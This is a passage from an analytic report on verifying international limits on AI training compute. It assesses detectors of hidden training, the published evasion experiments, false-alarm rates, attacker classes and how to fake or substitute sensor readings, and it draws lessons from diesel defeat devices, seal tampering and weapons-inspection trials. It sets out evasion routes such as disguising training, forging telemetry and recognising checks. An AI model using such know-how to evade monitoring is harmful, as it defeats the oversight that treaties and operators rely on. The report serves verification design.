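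For FLOP estimates, the direction of the error is easier to predict. In one job on an L40S chip, power was about 110 watts while the program waited and about 35 watts after it ended. Unless its overhead term covered the difference, an estimator that subtracted only 35 watts would count the other 75 as computation and overestimate the size of runs with many stalls. An estimate based on the chips' rated capacity would have a larger error, because over the month the GPUs used only 41.6% of the energy they would have used at full rated power.

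The users were also honest, and Lei and colleagues caution that a university cluster does not represent commercial ones. A company that trains one model for months probably runs fewer short jobs, but a stall there would affect more chips at once.

The older MIT data show other kinds of noise. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the cluster emptied for about a day every two to five weeks, which fits scheduled maintenance. Even after a correction to the clocks, in one minute out of ten, more than 14% of the GPUs in use had missing readings. A verifier who treated every gap as suspicious would raise many false alarms, but ignoring gaps would let an evader conceal activity in them.

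Such data are so scarce that a study from November 2026 still relies on records from 2021. Microsoft has published records of more than 44 million inference requests, but *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (2026) points out that public traces of this kind lack detailed power readings. Depending on one cluster is also risky. Samsi and colleagues mention a claim that researchers who relied heavily on a single Google dataset produced methods too closely fitted to it.

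### Ratios, scaling laws and fitted thresholds

A result is more likely to hold in a data centre if it follows from the mathematics of training than if it depends on a number someone chose because it worked on one machine. The best example is the ratio of computation in the backward pass to computation in the forward pass, which is the same on a laptop as on 100,000 chips. Wang and colleagues explain that, in a typical layer, the forward pass needs one matrix multiplication to produce the output. The backward pass needs two, one to work out how the layer's input should change and one to work out how its weights should change.

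Even this ratio holds only under some conditions. Light fine-tuning leaves most weights fixed, so it can skip most of the multiplications that calculate changes to weights, which lowers the total from about three times the work of inference to about twice. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also caught light fine-tuning less often than any other disguise, although they attribute this to the fine-tuning's small footprint and heavy mixing with inference. The ratio also compares numbers of operations, and converting these into watts reintroduces all the differences between chips.

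The large gap in network traffic between training and inference also has a structural cause, but the gap depends on training methods, which developers can change. It is therefore less likely to hold for a data centre than the ratio of multiplications, but more likely to hold than the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for their four chips.

A scaling law is a formula fitted to measurements at several sizes and used to predict results at other sizes. Wang and colleagues fit such laws for power and energy. Their main fine-tuning runs each used four chips, so 16 chips would be a modest extrapolation, but a prediction for 16,000 would be mostly a guess. Testing the formula on a size left out of the fit would give some idea of how far to trust it.

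Often a mechanism found on a few chips also holds in a data centre, but with different thresholds. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes a way to save energy by limiting a chip's power while it generates text. It argues that the underlying behaviour is not specific to Nvidia's newest generation, but that the points at which performance drops sharply differ between generations. Its solution is to calibrate automatically. A verifier could calibrate its thresholds for detecting training in the same way, if it had trusted samples of each type of chip.

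### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Its effect on a data centre depends on whether it is a rate per run or per window. The rate applies to windows, because they scored 26,496 windows of 30 seconds, and about 54% of the scored items were training, compared with 62% of runs. Each window describes one chip. A new window began every 15 seconds, so the windows cover about 110 hours, which is close to the dataset's 117 GPU-hours and far above its 65 hours of clock time.

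Suppose 100,000 chips do only permitted work for a day, and the verifier judges each window alone:

- A day has 86,400 seconds, or 2,880 windows of 30 seconds for each chip.
- For 100,000 chips, that makes 288 million windows.
- At 3.06%, the classifier raises about 8.8 million false flags.

With a new window every 15 seconds, as in the paper, the figure would be about 17.6 million.

Even 8.8 million flags are too many for inspectors to follow up, but each chip produces only about four an hour, so the verifier can wait for more flags from a chip before raising an alarm. The table compares three rules for when to raise one, under two extreme assumptions. The first is that errors occur independently in each window. The second is that 3.06% of the chips run a permitted job that the classifier always mistakes for training.

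| Rule for each chip | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, same jobs always flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any flagged window | 8.8 million | 8.8 million |
| At least 10 of 120 windows in an hour | About 9,400 | About 73,000 |
| At least 20 of 120 windows in an hour | About one every 500 days | About 73,000 |

If errors are independent, pooling nearly solves the problem. The rule of 20 would still catch a disguise that is flagged in 43% of windows, because it would produce about 52 flags an hour. But if errors are concentrated in particular jobs, waiting for more flags doesn't help, because those jobs will keep producing them.

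Real errors probably fall between these extremes. Tang and colleagues describe readings as "extremely correlated" with others taken at nearly the same time, and windows that overlap by half even share readings. A standard formula gives the number of independent windows that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n*effective = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two windows, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. The 120 windows in an hour are equivalent to about nine independent ones if *ρ* is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Watching for a month would not raise these figures above 10 and two, because the limit is 1/*ρ*. The formula assumes that all pairs of windows are equally correlated, which suits errors caused by the type of job. Errors caused by passing events, such as loading data, become less correlated over time, so watching for longer would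 reduce their effect further.

The published rate amounts to about 376 false flags among some 12,300 permitted windows. It is consistent with flags scattered across the 537 permitted runs, with flags on every window of about 16 runs, or with anything in between.

Errors are also correlated between chips. The 3,430 jobs that Tang and colleagues labelled produced more than 17,000 GPU records, because many jobs used several chips. If a company updates its chatbot software and the new version's activity resembles training, thousands of chips could trigger alarms within the same hour. An inspector might clear them all by examining one job, which would take much less work than investigating each alarm separately. But if the verifier then exempted that kind of job from future alarms, an evader would have good reason to imitate it.

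## How far can a toy adversary stand in for a state?

In the evasion tests described so far, the researchers acted as the cheating party, with small budgets and a few months at most. A treaty verifier would face a government with its own data centres, intelligence services and perhaps chip factories. The tests support different conclusions about such a government depending on whether the evasion worked and, if it failed, what stopped it.

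### Classes of attacker

In a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). Each class's budget is an upper limit for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One, with some security experience | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
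| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure. An insider has less money and skill but far more access |
| OC4: standard state operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

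The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The classes are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces them unchanged, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes its most dangerous adversary in nearly the same terms as OC5.

RAND's classes describe people who steal from an organisation, either by breaking in or, like the insiders in OC3, by misusing their access. An evader under a treaty already owns the computers. RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its models if its own government is willing to act against it on home soil. A verifier's equipment would be in that position from the start, so even OC5 may understate what the evader can do.

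Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposes a newer scheme that classifies attacks on chips with verification features by who the attacker is. Commercial actors mostly look for flaws in software. Well-resourced non-state groups can also attack selected chips physically, for instance by measuring their power use to extract secret keys. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about the supply chain, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture ends up in every chip in a production run. None of the evasion tests described above included an evader of that kind.

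The published tests are near the bottom of RAND's scale in money and staff. The student who tried to disguise training on two V100s worked alone over a summer, which is close to OC2. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their network limit on four chips, as a two-person project in a supervised research programme. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* also had two authors, and its 117 GPU-hours would have cost less than $1,200 even at $10 an hour. That is well within OC2's budget, although OC2 describes a lone attacker.

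A paper can also describe a much stronger evader than anyone has played. Monfared and colleagues consider an evader who controls both the chip and its host computer, which is roughly a state's position. But they offer their timing measurements as indications of what a chip is doing, and don't claim the measurements would withstand such an evader.

| | Toy adversary in the published tests | State evader |
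|---|---|---|
| Money | A $249 board, two old chips or a few rented ones | Up to $1 billion for one OC5 operation |
| People and time | One or two people for weeks or months | 1,000 people for years |
| Skill | Changes to ordinary AI software | Expertise years ahead of published research |
| Knowledge of the detector | Often complete, because the evader built it | Complete if a treaty discloses it, otherwise whatever spies can learn |
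| Control of equipment | Software settings, with the sensors off limits | Buildings, chips and possibly their manufacture |
| Acceptable waste | At most twice the GPU-hours, in the V100 experiment | Whatever the government thinks the model is worth |

The toy adversary is weaker than the state in every row except knowledge of the detector, where a researcher may know more than a spy could find out. The gap in skill may narrow. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers more powerful, so $10,000 may soon buy a better attack than it did in 2024. But states will have the same models, and probably better ones.

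### What a success or a failure implies

Each of RAND's adversary classes can do everything the classes below it can. If a student can make a training run look 41% smaller, a state can get the same result by using the same settings and chips against the same estimator. A verifier who learns of such an evasion has to fix the weakness it exploits, even if an amateur found it.

This reasoning applies only if the state wants to do the same job. The student trained on random tokens, so nobody knows whether those settings would produce a good model. A trick that hides a three-minute run may be useless for one that lasts three months, and a project with 1,000 staff has many more people who might reveal it. If a toy adversary succeeds, the detector has a weakness, but a state may not be able to exploit it at the scale it needs.

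A failed attempt to evade a detector is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose that one evasion idea in every hundred works against a particular detector. A researcher who tries 20 ideas has an 18% chance of finding one that works, while a team that tries 300 has a 95% chance. If the researcher fails, they may wrongly conclude that the detector is sound.

The larger team may also know kinds of attack that the researcher has never heard of. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND gives examples of states inventing new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Its experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the three lower classes, so even specialists can't say with confidence how far a toy adversary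 falls short.

A little notation makes the asymmetry precise. Let *M* be the set of monitors the verifier has, and *S* the set of evasions open to the evader. The verifier chooses a rule *d* for turning readings into alarms, and may use only rules whose false-positive rate stays below an agreed ceiling. Then:

*V*(*M*, *S*) = max over *d* of [ min over *s* in *S* of P(*d* flags *s*) ]

For each rule, the inner part finds the evasion that the rule catches least often. The outer part picks the rule with the highest detection rate in this worst case. *V* is therefore the highest detection rate that the verifier can guarantee, whichever evasion the evader chooses.

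Enlarging *S* can only lower *V* or leave it unchanged, because the minimum of a longer list is never higher than the minimum of a shorter one. Enlarging *M* can only raise *V* or leave it unchanged, because the verifier can always ignore a new monitor. If both grow, *V* can move either way, as these invented figures show:

| Monitors | Disguised training caught | Forged readings caught | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
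| Chip readings | 60% | Not an option for the evader | 60% |
| Chip readings | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Chip readings and a good power meter | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Chip readings and a poor power meter | 60% | 30% | 30% |

In the last two rows, unlike the first, the verifier has a meter and the evader can forge readings. The guarantee rises to 70% with the good meter and falls to 30% with the poor one.

The result for *M* also assumes that a new monitor gives the evader no new options. A device with a security flaw might let the evader interfere with the other monitors, in which case installing it enlarges *S* as well.

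### Is a simple monitor's score a lower bound?

Rahman and Tajdari describe their results as a lower bound. They argue that a real verifier would have more information than their nine chip readings, so it could only improve on the detection level they demonstrated. They make the same argument about layered systems, in which an evader has to get past monitors on the chip, in the cluster and at the building's power supply at once.

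The argument is correct if the evader's options stay the same, but deployment would add to those too. Rahman and Tajdari's evasions used ordinary PyTorch code on one machine at a time, with honest sensors. A state could write its own low-level code, spread work across thousands of machines and attack the sensors. A treaty would enlarge both *M* and *S*, so the notation gives no reason to expect a real detection rate above the published one.

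The published score also doesn't measure *V*. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on 20 families of evasion, only some of those available to a person with their skills and equipment. An untried evasion might be detected less often than any of these, so their lowest held-out score of 43% is, sampling error aside, an upper limit on the detection rate that a classifier built this way can guarantee. It is not an upper limit on *V*, because a different classifier might do better.

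More information helps a verifier only if the verifier uses it well. On the V100s, adding memory activity and interconnect traffic to the power readings made the FLOP estimate less accurate. *V* assumes that the verifier has found the best possible rule, but a real verifier with limited data may not find it. Each extra monitor that can raise an alarm by itself also adds false positives, so a fair comparison has to hold the overall false-positive rate fixed.

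When Rahman and Tajdari compare their work with that of Monfared and colleagues, they make the related claim that their results set an upper bound on what an adversary can hide from the nine readings. Trying 20 families can't establish such a bound, because they would have to rule out every way of hiding more, including those they didn't think of.

Two red teams could at least estimate how many evasions they had missed. If one found ten, the other found eight, and four were the same, a method ecologists use to count animals would put the total at about 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every evasion was equally easy to find. Since both teams would find the obvious ones first, the true total would probably be higher.

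### Should a test assume that the evader knows the detector?

In Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round, detection of some evasions fell to 6%. They call this round a "disaster scenario", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. The 2026 forum reply to their work argues that no theft would be necessary, because two states that distrust each other would each insist on inspecting a detector before accepting it in a treaty, and the evader would learn the design from that inspection.

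The right assumption depends on which of Rahman and Tajdari's two evaders is being tested. A cloud company that watches for customers who disguise their training can keep its classifier private, as banks do with their fraud detection methods. The white-box result shows how serious a failure it would be if someone stole that classifier.

For a state that owns the data centre, the reply is the stronger argument. Rahman and Tajdari's design for that case runs the monitoring software on the evader's premises, with hardware checks to prevent the evader from replacing it. Few governments would let a rival install secret software beside their most valuable computers. They would also want to know why an alarm went off before accepting an accusation. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, so anyone who wants to evade this version can already study it.

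Under a treaty, the verifier could perhaps disclose what the sensors measure but not the classifier it uses to interpret the readings. The prover could then check that no trade secrets leave the building, while the verifier analysed the data at home. This would keep the classifier secret for a time, but only if the verifier could keep out the intelligence services of an OC5 state, which it would be unwise to rely on for the life of a treaty.

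Cryptographers have long designed ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything except the key. Verification can borrow this approach by publishing the method and keeping the timing secret. The forum reply suggests making the measurements and algorithms public, but keeping the schedule of checks secret and changing it regularly. Monfared and colleagues send their test calculations to the chip on a random schedule. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system in which the prover commits to a record of its work before the verifier picks random entries to examine. The commitment comes first because a prover who knew the selection in advance could falsify the other entries.

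The chance that random checks expose at least one false record is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − *fq*)^*m*

Here *f* is the share of records that are false, *q* is the chance that a check on a false record exposes it, and *m* is the number of checks. If 1% of records are false and every check works, 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing the evader. If each check works only 43% of the time, that chance falls to about 73%. If the evader has found a method that the check can't detect at all, *q* is zero and no number of checks will expose the evader.

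A secret schedule therefore keeps an evader from timing its compliance to match the checks. It doesn't protect against a flaw in the check itself, which a white-box evader can study for years, so a test of random sampling still has to include an evader who knows how each check works.

### The assumption of untampered readings

Most of the experiments excluded the simplest way to deceive a monitor, which is to falsify what it reports. The V100 rules forbade any interference with the sensors. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the evader can't alter the chip's readings, switch them off or send the verifier invented ones.

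Without this assumption, an evader could substitute readings from an honest job, and the classifier would flag the hidden training no more often than it would flag the honest job. *V* then couldn't exceed the agreed false-positive ceiling. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the false-positive rate was 3.06%, so substitution would cut the 98.9% detection rate for training to around 3%.

Current chips don't justify the assumption. According to Monfared and colleagues, anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Processors from Intel and AMD include protected areas meant to keep data safe even from the machine's owner, but researchers have broken into these repeatedly. They have also broken Nvidia's equivalent at low cost, and Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against advanced physical attacks.

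Monfared and colleagues distinguish four situations according to what the verifier can trust:

- neither the host nor the GPU
- a protected area on the host, but not the GPU
- a secure mode, supplied by the chip's maker, that covers both
- the whole host, but not the GPU.

Even the secure mode doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how the chip spent its time. So none of the four situations provides what Rahman and Tajdari's results require.

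They acknowledge this and list what a future chip would need: a way to read the counters that the owner can't alter, signed messages to the verifier that the owner can't replace or replay, and a check that the monitoring software is genuine. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Ansari judges that adapting the counters already on chips is the cheapest route but the weakest against a determined adversary, because those counters were designed for finding software faults.

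How far a verifier can trust a chip also depends on the nationality of its maker. A Chinese verifier would have little reason to trust a signed reading from an American chip in an American data centre, because the prover's government might have influenced the chip's design. An American verifier might trust the same chip more in a Chinese data centre, but would worry that its owner had tampered with it. A bench test in which the experimenter trusts the manufacturer doesn't address either problem.

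Network checks rest on similar assumptions. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol, the prover installs the monitoring software and attests that it covers every link between machines and that nobody has changed the figures. In the weakest version, the verifier takes the prover's word for this. A stronger version adds cryptographic evidence from the hardware, which again raises the question of who controls the hardware.

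In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya claims that a verifier can manage with "only trust in physics and basic cryptography". His team's network device largely achieves this, because each side checks the device with equipment it trusts. But Cankaya and colleagues say the design depends on the device being the only channel out of the data centre. They compare ensuring this to dealing with an insider threat, since the verifier has to stop the prover from communicating secretly with the prover's own machines.

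They also argue that a demonstration with one server would represent larger installations, which would just contain more of the same equipment. This is reasonable for data processing but less convincing for the only-channel assumption. Inspectors can see every cable attached to one server on a bench, but in a building with thousands of servers they have to find every cable, and the evader needs them to miss only one.

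### When the same people play both sides

The V100 experimenter built the estimator and then tried to fool it, and Rahman and Tajdari designed both the classifier and the evasions. This makes the evader stronger in one respect, because someone who wrote the detector knows its details without having to steal or guess them, and can test a weakness right away.

But builders tend to attack the parts of a system they have thought about. If they overlooked a signal when designing the detector, they will probably overlook it again when playing the evader. Rahman and Tajdari wrote both their monitor and their evasions in terms of how PyTorch programs affect nine readings. An engineer who designs power supplies might have started elsewhere.

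An experimenter who plays both sides also decides who moves last. Rahman and Tajdari ended their last round by rebuilding the classifier that some white-box evasions had beaten. If they had stopped before rebuilding it, their results would have supported a much more pessimistic conclusion. Under a treaty, the two sides keep responding to each other for as long as the agreement lasts.

Motives can affect results even when the experimenters are honest. A researcher who has spent months on a detector may stop looking for flaws once the results seem publishable. One who set out to show that verification is hopeless may leave easily fixed flaws in place. Neither has as much reason to keep trying as a government that believes its security depends on the result.

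### When a failure does carry over

Toy adversaries are still worth using. They find real flaws with few resources, including some that an attacker could exploit without being a state. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks depend mainly on mistakes by the defender. A verification system with such mistakes would fail against a student as well as a state, so students can test for them.

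A failed evasion can also be strong evidence if a limit that applies to everyone stopped the evader. Physics, cryptography and cost all impose limits, though a state with money and patience can get further against some than others.

Physical limits make hidden training slower or more expensive for a state, but don't prevent it. A training run needs a certain number of operations, and each takes energy and time on a chip, whether a state or a student runs it. But a state can reduce the energy per operation with newer chips or different number formats, so a lower limit measured on one old GPU may be too high. It can also hide a little training among a lot of inference. At one training token for every 20 served to users, the training takes nearly eight times as long, but a state with enough real inference to hide the training in could wait, or use eight times as many chips.

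How much a data limit constrains an evader depends on what the evader wants to move. Cankaya and colleagues consider whether hardware faults could carry secret information past their network device. Public data suggest one unexpected failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faults at this rate could carry roughly 1,000 bits a day. Sending out a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about three million years, which is too long even for a state. But 1,000 bits is also about 125 characters of text, and some short answers could be very valuable. Cankaya and colleagues call for more work on covert tasks with tiny but important outputs, and they place no limit on secret data coming in.

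A bandwidth cap is a weaker limit, because the number of bytes training needs depends on the method, and a state's researchers may have better methods than the published ones. So if a student fails to train a model through a narrow link, that is mostly evidence about the methods the student knew.

**Cryptography.** A verifier who holds a fingerprint of some data needs to know that the prover can't later produce different data with the same fingerprint. For a well-designed 256-bit fingerprint, finding two matching sets of data takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸. At 10²¹ attempts a second, a machine would need about ten billion years. A billion-dollar budget makes no practical difference, so a student's failure to find a match is about as informative as a state's.

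The protection depends on the fingerprint's length and whether it uses a secret key. With a 128-bit fingerprint and no key, the same machine would need about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which would take a fraction of a second. Even a perfect fingerprint only protects data that passed through the device. A state would look for a way around it, perhaps through a hidden cable, a stolen key or a compromised chip, none of which a test of the mathematics covers.

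Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the remaining ways to hide training would be uneconomic for the largest models. The forum reply objects that this may not deter people without a commercial motive, since they can pay and wait. RAND adds that states maintain their tools and teams permanently, so another operation costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing.

In the hidden-site simulation, Rahman estimated that the hardware to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at small, unregistered sites would cost $31 million, and that reaching 10²⁶ would cost $3.8 billion. The first is about 3% of an OC5 budget and the second is nearly four times that budget. But RAND's OC5 figure is for a single operation against a single target, and a government might spend far more on a model that it thought would decide a war. Cost is a firmer barrier when each extra chip needs separate work, as in Ansari's example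 of rewiring circuits, though a state might avoid that expense by compromising the factory.

To include cost, let *S*(*c*) be the set of evasions that cost at most *c* times as much as doing the same work openly. As *c* rises, the evader has more options, so *V* can only fall or stay level. The V100 experiment stopped at *c* = 2, at least for GPU-hours, so its results don't cover an evader who would accept *c* = 10, as a state might.

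### Likely to be caught, or too small to matter

A verifier may not need to make evasion impossible. In the MIRI draft, Cankaya adopts a standard from cryptography that assumes a covert adversary, the kind of evader Shavit also had in mind, who will cheat only while it can avoid exposure. The system succeeds if cheating is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Cheating is deterred, on this view, when:

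*p* × *C* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of being caught, *C* is the evader's loss if caught, and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If *C* is ten times *G*, a detection rate just above 10% is enough to deter cheating.

This makes imperfect detectors much more useful, because the verifier only has to catch the evader once. If a detector has a 5% chance of catching a violation in any given week, and the weeks are independent, it will catch a year-long violation 93% of the time.

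The assumption of independence is doubtful when the evader is a state. Cankaya acknowledges that an evader can build a copy of the verification system and practise on it in secret. It would then use only a method that had worked reliably on the copy, and the chance of detection might be close to zero every week. He suggests two difficulties for the evader. The method has to defeat every layer of monitoring at once, and the verifier can keep old records and examine them again years later with better software, which the state could not have practised against.

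The evader may also be able to explain away a detection. A mismatch between a record and a check could come from a violation, a software error or a random chip fault, and a large cluster would have dozens of hardware failures on an ordinary day. If the verifier notices 80% of violations but can prove only a quarter of those, the value of *p* that matters to the evader is 20%. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would end in a clear finding of error or malice.

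A larger problem is that *G* and *C* are political judgements. If a government expects a new model to give it a decisive military advantage, *G* may be greater than any penalty, and then even certain detection wouldn't deter it. It might also plan to abandon the treaty openly once the model was ready. Against such a government, the verifier needs to detect the violation early enough for other states to respond, so time to detection matters more than the eventual detection rate. None of the toy experiments was designed to measure time to detection over a realistic training run.

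It is also harder to ensure that hidden computing is "too small to matter" when the evader is patient. Kimpson and colleagues' lowest estimate of the computation that power readings couldn't exclude was 5.9% of declared capacity, and it assumed several extra powers for the verifier. If that share held in a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would equal 5,900 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six and a half months. A state that could wait two years would need less than 2% of the data centre for the same computation. A verifier would therefore have to set a limit on total hidden computing over the years an evader might wait, and derive from it the percentage a monitor has to detect.

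## What do arms control and emissions testing teach about staged tests?

Arms-control researchers and car regulators have staged compliance checks for decades, and later events have sometimes shown how far to trust the results. Each of the five cases below used a small sample, a stand-in for the real object, or a mock inspection.

| Case | What the researchers tested | Who played the cheat |
|---|---|---|
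| Diesel cars, 2014 | Exhaust from three cars on ordinary roads | Nobody, but one manufacturer really was cheating |
| Security seals, from the 1990s | 94 kinds of seal in a laboratory | The researchers |
| Field Test FT-34, 1967 | Whether inspectors could tell 40 real nuclear weapons from 32 fakes | Organisers and staff at the weapons plants |
| British and Norwegian mock inspections, 2008–2010 | Inspections of mock weapons sites, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium | Nobody |
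| Neutron comparison, 2016 | Metal objects in place of warheads | The researchers |

### Three cars and 94 seals

Testers check whether a car's exhaust meets legal limits by running the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the team fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three also went through laboratory tests at the California regulator. According to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a team member, the award was about $69,387,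 little more than a third of the budget the university had proposed.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported tests of diesel cars, including two Volkswagens. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other 5 to 20 times.

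These readings showed that passing the laboratory test did not guarantee low emissions on the road, but they did not prove cheating, since a broken part or unusually demanding driving could also raise emissions. Testing the same car in both settings helps separate these explanations, because a broken part should raise emissions in the laboratory too. Proof of fraud came in September 2015, when Volkswagen, after regulators had pressed it for an explanation, admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions fully only while the test was running. In his slides, Thiruvengadam says serendipity played a major role in the discovery and credits the California regulator with having "carried the torch".

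Two cars also could not show how common the problem was. ICCT (2014) widened the evidence to 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, including the American measurements. ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered cheating devices among the unknowns about American vehicle emissions. A small study can therefore expose a false claim with little effort, but establishing intent and scale takes much more work, often by someone with legal powers.

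Seals are a simpler case because the researchers only had to show that a mechanism could fail. A tamper-indicating seal is meant to show afterwards whether someone has opened a container or door, not to keep anyone out. An AI verifier might need seals on the boxes that hold its meters and network devices.

At Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, Johnston and Garcia's team studied 94 seals from companies and the US government and learned to defeat all of them (*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*). Most of the seals were widely used, some for critical purposes. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) counted 132 successful entries, on seals ranging from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices.

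Defeating all 94 seal designs is stronger evidence than defeating one. If one seal in 20 had been beyond the team's ability, and the 94 had been a random sample, the chance of defeating them all would have been under 1%. The sample was probably not random, but it is hard to argue that the team had just picked a few bad products. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, later assessed another 198 seals. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, concluded that every seal can be defeated and that makers, sellers and users usually greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

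Attackers in a laboratory test have time, privacy and spare seals to practise on. A thief may have none of these, so the tests may overstate the risk to an ordinary shipment. But a government that hosts foreign inspectors would have all three. Seals could still help for short periods, if an inspector returns before the host has had time to defeat them.

### When the tested party can recognise the test

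The official emissions test failed even though the laboratory's instruments were accurate, because the software made the cars' emissions during a test different from their emissions at any other time.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often the evader recognises the check. Let *r* be the chance that it does, and *q* the chance that the check exposes a violation if it doesn't. If the evader complies whenever it recognises a check, it passes with probability:

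P(pass) = 1 − (1 − *r*)*q*

Suppose the verifier begins with a 50% suspicion of cheating, honest parties always pass, and *q* is 90%. If the evader never recognises the check, one pass lowers the suspicion to about 9%. If the evader recognises 95% of checks, one pass lowers it only to about 49%. Better instruments raise *q*, but this makes almost no difference when *r*, the share of checks the evader recognises, is close to one.

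The AI checks described so far differ in how easily an operator can recognise them. Calibration is exposed in much the same way as the emissions test. An inspector who calibrates a FLOP estimator on known jobs assumes that the chip will behave the same way later. If the operator can tell calibration jobs from ordinary work, the constants may be accurate only for calibration. Monfared and colleagues' timing probes arrive as requests, so an operator knows when it is answering one, even if it could not predict when the request would come. Their memory probe is less exposed because the test data has to stay on the chip between requests.

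The random checks of committed records in MIRI's draft avoid the problem, because by the time a record is chosen it is too late for an evader to behave differently. Continuous monitoring also avoids it, because an evader can't get by with behaving only during inspections. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. For AI, they propose continuous monitoring of computing as the main layer, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong. However, continuous monitoring also gives an evader a constant opportunity to learn what the monitors miss.

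Inspectors can recognise a test too. In FT-34, they had to judge whether each weapon was real or fake, and 44% were fake. Treaty inspectors who had seen only genuine weapons for years might look less carefully.

### Access, accuracy and secrets

FT-34, a US test of inspecting nuclear weapons destruction, was much larger than any published test of AI verification. In 1967, the United States was considering a proposal for it and the Soviet Union each to destroy nuclear weapons and move the uranium and plutonium to peaceful uses. The government wanted to know whether inspectors could confirm the destruction without learning how the weapons worked. *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1969) reports that the test ran at four weapons plants over four months and used about 43 person-years of work.

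The 26 main inspectors were American military officers, all but one on active duty, with some training or experience in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They worked in teams of two or four at four levels of access, with each level adding to the one before.

| Most revealing access allowed | Fakes recognised | Real weapons wrongly called fake | Classified items exposed during the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
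| Outside of the weapon | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| View through access doors, Geiger counter | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Photographs, more precise radiation instruments | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 112 |

At the lowest level, the inspectors were right about half the time. Someone who called every weapon real would have been right 56% of the time. With X-rays, the inspectors were right about four times in five, but no team correctly identified all 18 weapons in a batch. The organisers had designed one type of fake to pass at every level, so they expected inspectors with X-rays to recognise at most 75% of the fakes.

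The inspectors' "fake" verdicts were also more reliable because so many of the weapons were fake. When a team with X-rays called a weapon fake in this exercise, it was right about 91% of the time. If only one weapon in 100 had been fake and the error rates had stayed the same, the team would have been right about 11% of the time.

More expertise did not help much. After the field test, five teams of specialists from the weapons laboratories judged the same objects on paper, and with X-rays they recognised 58% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the officers had. They classified every object correctly only when they had information equivalent to watching the complete disassembly. Team size also made little difference. Detection depended on access, which also exposed the secrets.

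The agency concluded that a purpose-built site, with masked weapons and blended materials, could cut the number of items leaked at the lowest level from 34 to one, but inspectors would then be close to guessing about the weapons. No arrangement the organisers tested gave both high confidence and good secrecy.

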